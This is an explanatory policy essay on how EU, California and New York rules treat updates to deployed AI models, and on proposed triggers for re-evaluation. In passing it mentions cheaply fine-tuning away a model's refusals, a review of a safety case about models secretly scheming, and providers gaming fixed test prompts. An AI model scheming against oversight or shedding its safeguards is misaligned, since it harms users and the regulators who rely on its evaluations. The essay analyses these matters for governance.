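The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models separately from the systems that companies build on them. Providers must keep a model's technical documentation, including its evaluation results, up to date. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk, and Article 55 requires its provider to evaluate the model and reduce that risk. These duties began on 2 August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine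 providers that break them. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for general-purpose models, a model begins with its large pretraining run, and everything the same provider later does to it, before or after release, counts as part of the same model. A provider that fine-tunes its model and keeps the name has therefore not created a new model in law, though it has to update the documentation. One legal "model" can contain dozens of snapshots, so it resembles an alias more than a pinned identifier.

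Another company that modifies the model can become a provider itself. The guidelines set an indicative threshold of one third of the computation that went into the original:

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}}.$$

For a model trained with $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, the modifier would have to use more than $2 \times 10^{25}$ to cross the threshold. A company that used $10^{23}$ operations to train away the model's refusals would reach only 0.5% of the threshold, although the result could be far more dangerous than the original. Abraham and Bucknall object that the threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and ignores many changes to the rest of the system. They are right, since a new system prompt uses no training computation.

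They connect the threshold with Article 25, but that article concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and the Act has a different test for those. A change is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. The provider then needs a new assessment. An edited prompt or filter could meet this test because the test applies to the whole system, but a general chatbot is not normally high-risk.

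### When the Code of Practice requires an update

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, covers more of the served system. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined. Providers who sign the safety chapter send the EU's AI Office a Model Report for their systemic-risk models, explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable and what would invalidate that judgement.

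Providers must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code's examples include further post-training, access to more tools, more computation per answer, and a material change in how people use the model or build it into systems. If a provider makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new risk assessment and update the report before offering the change to customers. Providers must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant has changed.

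Abraham and Bucknall criticize current frameworks for using words such as "material" without tying them to clear thresholds. The Code gives no number for how far a refusal rate may fall, but its test doesn't depend on which component changed. If a provider justified releasing a model by citing a biology filter, removing the filter undermines that justification even though the weights stay the same. Changing the router or fallback model can also undermine it.

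The test covers a limited range of harms because the Code concentrates on systemic risks, such as mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. A provider that deleted the helpline instruction from a chatbot's system prompt would probably not have to update its report, even if the chatbot then mishandled many more conversations about self-harm.

The Code also lets a provider skip some of the work on a particular risk, including independent outside evaluation, when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. A model qualifies if the provider foresees no materially different way for harm to occur, the model scores no higher on lightweight tests of the relevant abilities, and the provider knows of no difference in design or safeguards that would increase the risk. This is sensible for small updates, but the lightweight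 tests are weak evidence about refusals, because a model can lose some of its refusals without gaining any ability.

The full reports go to the AI Office, and the public gets a summary only where publishing one helps to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore be able to follow changes that outside researchers can't see.

### California lets developers write the test

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an older one. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

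A frontier model is one trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A model trained with $9 \times 10^{25}$ operations could therefore become a frontier model long after release if its developer used another $2 \times 10^{25}$ on updates, bringing the total to $1.1 \times 10^{26}$.

The California Legislature did not define "substantially modified". Instead, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a modification is large enough to need a report. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantially modified models but don't have to publish how they decide which ones qualify.

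A large developer can change its own test if it publishes the new framework with a justification within 30 days. The law requires a justification only when the developer changes its framework, and it requires a report for a modified model. Ristea and Mavroudis describe the law more broadly, as requiring developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification of an AI system.

The law is unclear on whether a new prompt, filter or router can make a model "substantially modified", but these changes probably fall outside it unless a developer's framework includes them. The law identifies frontier models by the computation used to train them, and it twice mentions combining a model with "other software", which suggests that the surrounding parts are separate from the model. It also defines an AI model as a kind of "system" and a weight as a number "in a frontier model", which suggests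 that a model is more than its weights, but the first reading seems more natural.

Even a legally required report does not have to identify the snapshot that was tested. It must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that includes this information meets the requirement, so a card as vague about its snapshots as GPT-5's could comply.

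The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer removed a biology filter but left a card online describing it as active, the attorney general might argue that the card was now misleading. The developer could reply that the statement was true when it published the card, and the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

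The duty to report critical safety incidents also covers unauthorised changes, but only those that alter a model's weights and result in death or injury. The unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 would not have met that definition, because it did not change the weights and caused no known injury.

An older California law defines change more broadly. It requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data before they release a system or a substantial modification of one. A substantial modification is any update that materially changes the system's functionality or performance, which could include a new router. But the developer only has to document the training data, so users would learn little about the router.

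New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law, so how it applies to prompts and filters is similarly unclear. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

### Government access before release

The US federal government examines some models before their public release. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) described the result as licensing in practice. The government had used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market that month, and OpenAI had limited the first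 release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Outsiders don't know how the version that officials examine relates to the version that the developer releases. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. The two versions could differ after a month, since Anthropic trained and added a new cybersecurity classifier in the 19 days between Fable's suspension and its return.

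The government could close much of this gap by asking the developer for a list of hashes when it receives the model and another at release, then retesting whatever had changed. Officials would still need access to the developer's machines, or some technical proof, to verify the second list.

### Triggers based on behaviour and components

Abraham and Bucknall propose to replace the general phrase "material change" with three kinds of trigger, each with its own duty.

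A capability trigger applies when a change moves benchmark scores beyond a fixed threshold, significantly alters how often the model refuses a fixed set of unsafe requests, or gives the model a new dangerous ability. The provider then has to repeat the full evaluation, and regulators may have to reconsider the system's legal classification.

A drift trigger applies when the model's behavioural fingerprint, measured over a large set of prompts, changes too much. For example, the content of its answers may change, or it may stop following a required output format. The provider must then update its documentation but need not repeat every safety test.

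A component trigger applies whenever the provider changes a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, tool, tokenizer or limit on computation per answer. The provider logs the change and discloses it within a fixed period, even if nobody has measured an effect.

Abraham and Bucknall call their numerical thresholds illustrative, but the paper contains no numbers. Choosing them is harder than it may seem. Suppose that a model handles 95% of unsafe requests correctly and the provider draws a fresh random sample of 400 such requests for each test. The standard error of the difference between two tests is

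$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{400}} \approx 1.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

With a threshold of 1 point, an unchanged model would set off the trigger about half the time. With a threshold of 5 points, it would do so in fewer than 0.2% of comparisons, but a real fall from 95% to 92% would usually go unnoticed. Using the same prompts each time reduces the noise, and using more prompts reduces it further. The thresholds also need a fixed baseline, preferably the version in the system card, so that small changes can't add up unnoticed.

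The list of components omits the weights. A provider could fine-tune a model or switch to a 4-bit copy without disclosing it, as long as the measured effects stayed below both behavioural thresholds, even though a new tokenizer would always need a log entry. Adding weights and numerical precision to the list would fix this with little extra work.

### A fine-tune, a new prompt and a new fallback

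The table applies the rules and the proposal to the same changes, which shows most clearly how they differ. It assumes that the provider makes each change to its own systemic-risk model without renaming it.

| Change | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | Three triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | New assessment before release if the change materially undermines the safety justification | New report if the developer's own test counts it as substantial | New evaluation or documentation if behaviour crosses a threshold, otherwise nothing |
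| New system prompt | The same test, so usually no update | Probably no report | A log entry, and more if behaviour crosses a threshold |
| New fallback model | The same test, so it depends on what the fallback can do | Probably no new report for the main model | A log entry, and more if behaviour crosses a threshold |

Existing law handles fine-tunes more easily than other changes, and OpenAI's August card for GPT-5.6 is an example of a report on updated weights under an old name. But to predict whether a particular fine-tune will lead to a report under the California law, a reader also has to consult the developer's framework.

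Existing rules handle changes to the system prompt worst. Fable 5 handled conversations about self-harm far better with the claude.ai prompt than without a system prompt. Removing the relevant instructions could therefore do more harm than many fine-tunes, yet it would probably not lead to a report under either the Code or SB 53. With the component trigger, users would at least learn the date of the edit.

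Replacing the fallback model can matter just as much. Suppose a classifier sends 60% of the tasks in a biology test to a fallback model that solves 10% of them, and the provider replaces that model with one that solves 40%. The named system's score rises by $0.6 \times 30 = 18$ points, although neither the main model nor the classifier has changed. The new fallback may have its own system card, but that card won't show how often users of the main model get the fallback instead.

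A log entry would not solve every problem with routing. For instance, Anthropic had disclosed Fable 5's hidden safeguards in the system card, but users still couldn't tell which answers the safeguards affected.

### Why evidence doesn't carry over by itself

Other industries handle this problem with configuration management. They record exactly what a system consists of, control changes to it, and retest it after each change. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) applies the idea to Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers argue that without change control and repeated tests, evidence about version $X$ provides no guarantee for version $X + \delta$, however small the change $\delta$ is.

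They point to the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024. The security company had validated its product, but then sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. They also cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which in 2012 deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. The CrowdStrike case is the closer parallel to an edited prompt or filter, because the update changed the program's configuration, not its main code.

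These examples show that a small change can have a large effect, but most small changes don't. Evidence about version $X$ is still some evidence about $X + \delta$. Its strength depends on what changed and whether anyone has compared the two versions. The reviewers' conclusion is strongest where a failure could cause severe harm, because a provider then needs better grounds than a record of successful updates.

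DeepMind handles updates differently, by leaving a safety margin. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, it sets alert thresholds below dangerous levels of ability. If a model stays below the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that models it develops before the next scheduled round of tests won't reach the dangerous level either. This saves a lot of testing and works if ability grows slowly enough. The reviewers worry that developers are trying to improve some of the abilities that models must lack for the safety case to hold, such as awareness of their situation. A safety margin for ability also doesn't protect against a prompt edit that removes a safeguard.

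The reviewers recommend that a safety case state how long it is meant to hold and what would invalidate it, such as a model update, a jump in ability or a wider deployment. It should also record the versions of the model and its monitors. This fits well with the Code of Practice, which already calls for providers to name the conditions that would undermine their justification. A provider could list the removal of a particular filter as one such condition, which would avoid a dispute over whether the removal was "material".

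### Cost, delay, secrecy and gaming

Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist fixed triggers because they would raise compliance costs, expose providers to more audits and reduce the flexibility that silent updates allow. They reply that aviation, medicines and medical devices already have formal rules on reporting and retesting changes, though they don't claim that AI poses identical risks. But those industries change their products much less often. Six people spent about four person-months in total reviewing DeepMind's safety case, and half of the versions behind deepseek-chat lasted nine weeks or less. Regulators can't demand a review of that depth for every update, which is a good reason to require only a log entry for most changes.

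The existing rules leave some room to release urgent safety fixes quickly, though a duty to evaluate first could delay them. California allows the report to appear together with the modified model, and a provider that only tightens a filter will rarely undermine its safety justification under the Code. Returning to an earlier version is even easier, because the old evaluation applies again if the provider restores the whole configuration. Speed and prior evaluation conflict when the fix requires new training, because retraining to stop one kind of harm may cause another. In that case, a regulator could allow immediate release, with the model marked as untested and a deadline for the evaluation results.

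Notices, like published manifests, could also tip off attackers. SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. They must keep the full text for five years and, as far as is safe, describe what they left out and why. The reviewers of DeepMind's case similarly recommend that developers acknowledge confidential evidence and show it to trusted reviewers. For most prompt and filter changes, a public date and a general description would be enough for researchers to know which results might be out of date, and the regulator could hold the remaining details.

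The hardest objection to answer is that providers who know a trigger's test prompts can keep behaviour stable on those prompts while it changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving secret tests to qualified outsiders, but concede that this would only reduce the problem. Rotation also makes scores from different months hard to compare. An evaluator can avoid this by running each new test on both the old and the new version, but only if the provider keeps the old one available.

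### Changes in court

Customers have started to sue over changes to served models, though so far mainly over value for money. *Anthropic Users Want Payback For 'Degraded' Claude Service* (Varona, July 2026) reports on a proposed class action in which a subscriber alleges that Anthropic reduced paying users' access to Claude and made backend decisions that lowered its quality. According to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic faces a class action over charging Claude Pro and Max subscribers* (2026), a complaint by Isabelo Pascual cites the Claude Code faults of March and April and a change on 26 March that made session limits run out faster at peak times.

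Panin (2026), in *Your Business Is Losing Money on AI You Don’t Control*, reports that by November Anthropic was defending a consolidated case, *In re Claude Service Degradation Litigation*. Panin runs a company that builds AI computing hardware and argues that businesses should run models themselves. He says the alleged period of degraded service ran from 4 March to 6 May. On the first date, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort. The last of the three faults ended on 20 April, but Anthropic raised its usage limits only on 6 May, so the period seems to reflect complaints about both the faults and the limits.

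The plaintiffs have an unusual advantage because Anthropic itself published the dates and causes of the faults. Customers of a less open provider would have to show from the model's answers alone that something had changed. This gives providers a reason to publish less about their mistakes, unless the law requires all providers to disclose them. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports that, in a separate lawsuit over advertising, a judge let claims about the promise of "5x or 20x more usage" proceed, including one for breach of contract.

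The US government has treated a provider's power to change its model as a danger in itself. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

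The government's argument could apply to almost any hosted model, since providers can alter the models they run. A rule requiring notice of changes would not resolve the concern, because a military customer worried about sabotage would not trust the provider to report it. Such a customer would need a copy of the weights on its own machines, or a system that blocks any configuration the customer has not approved.
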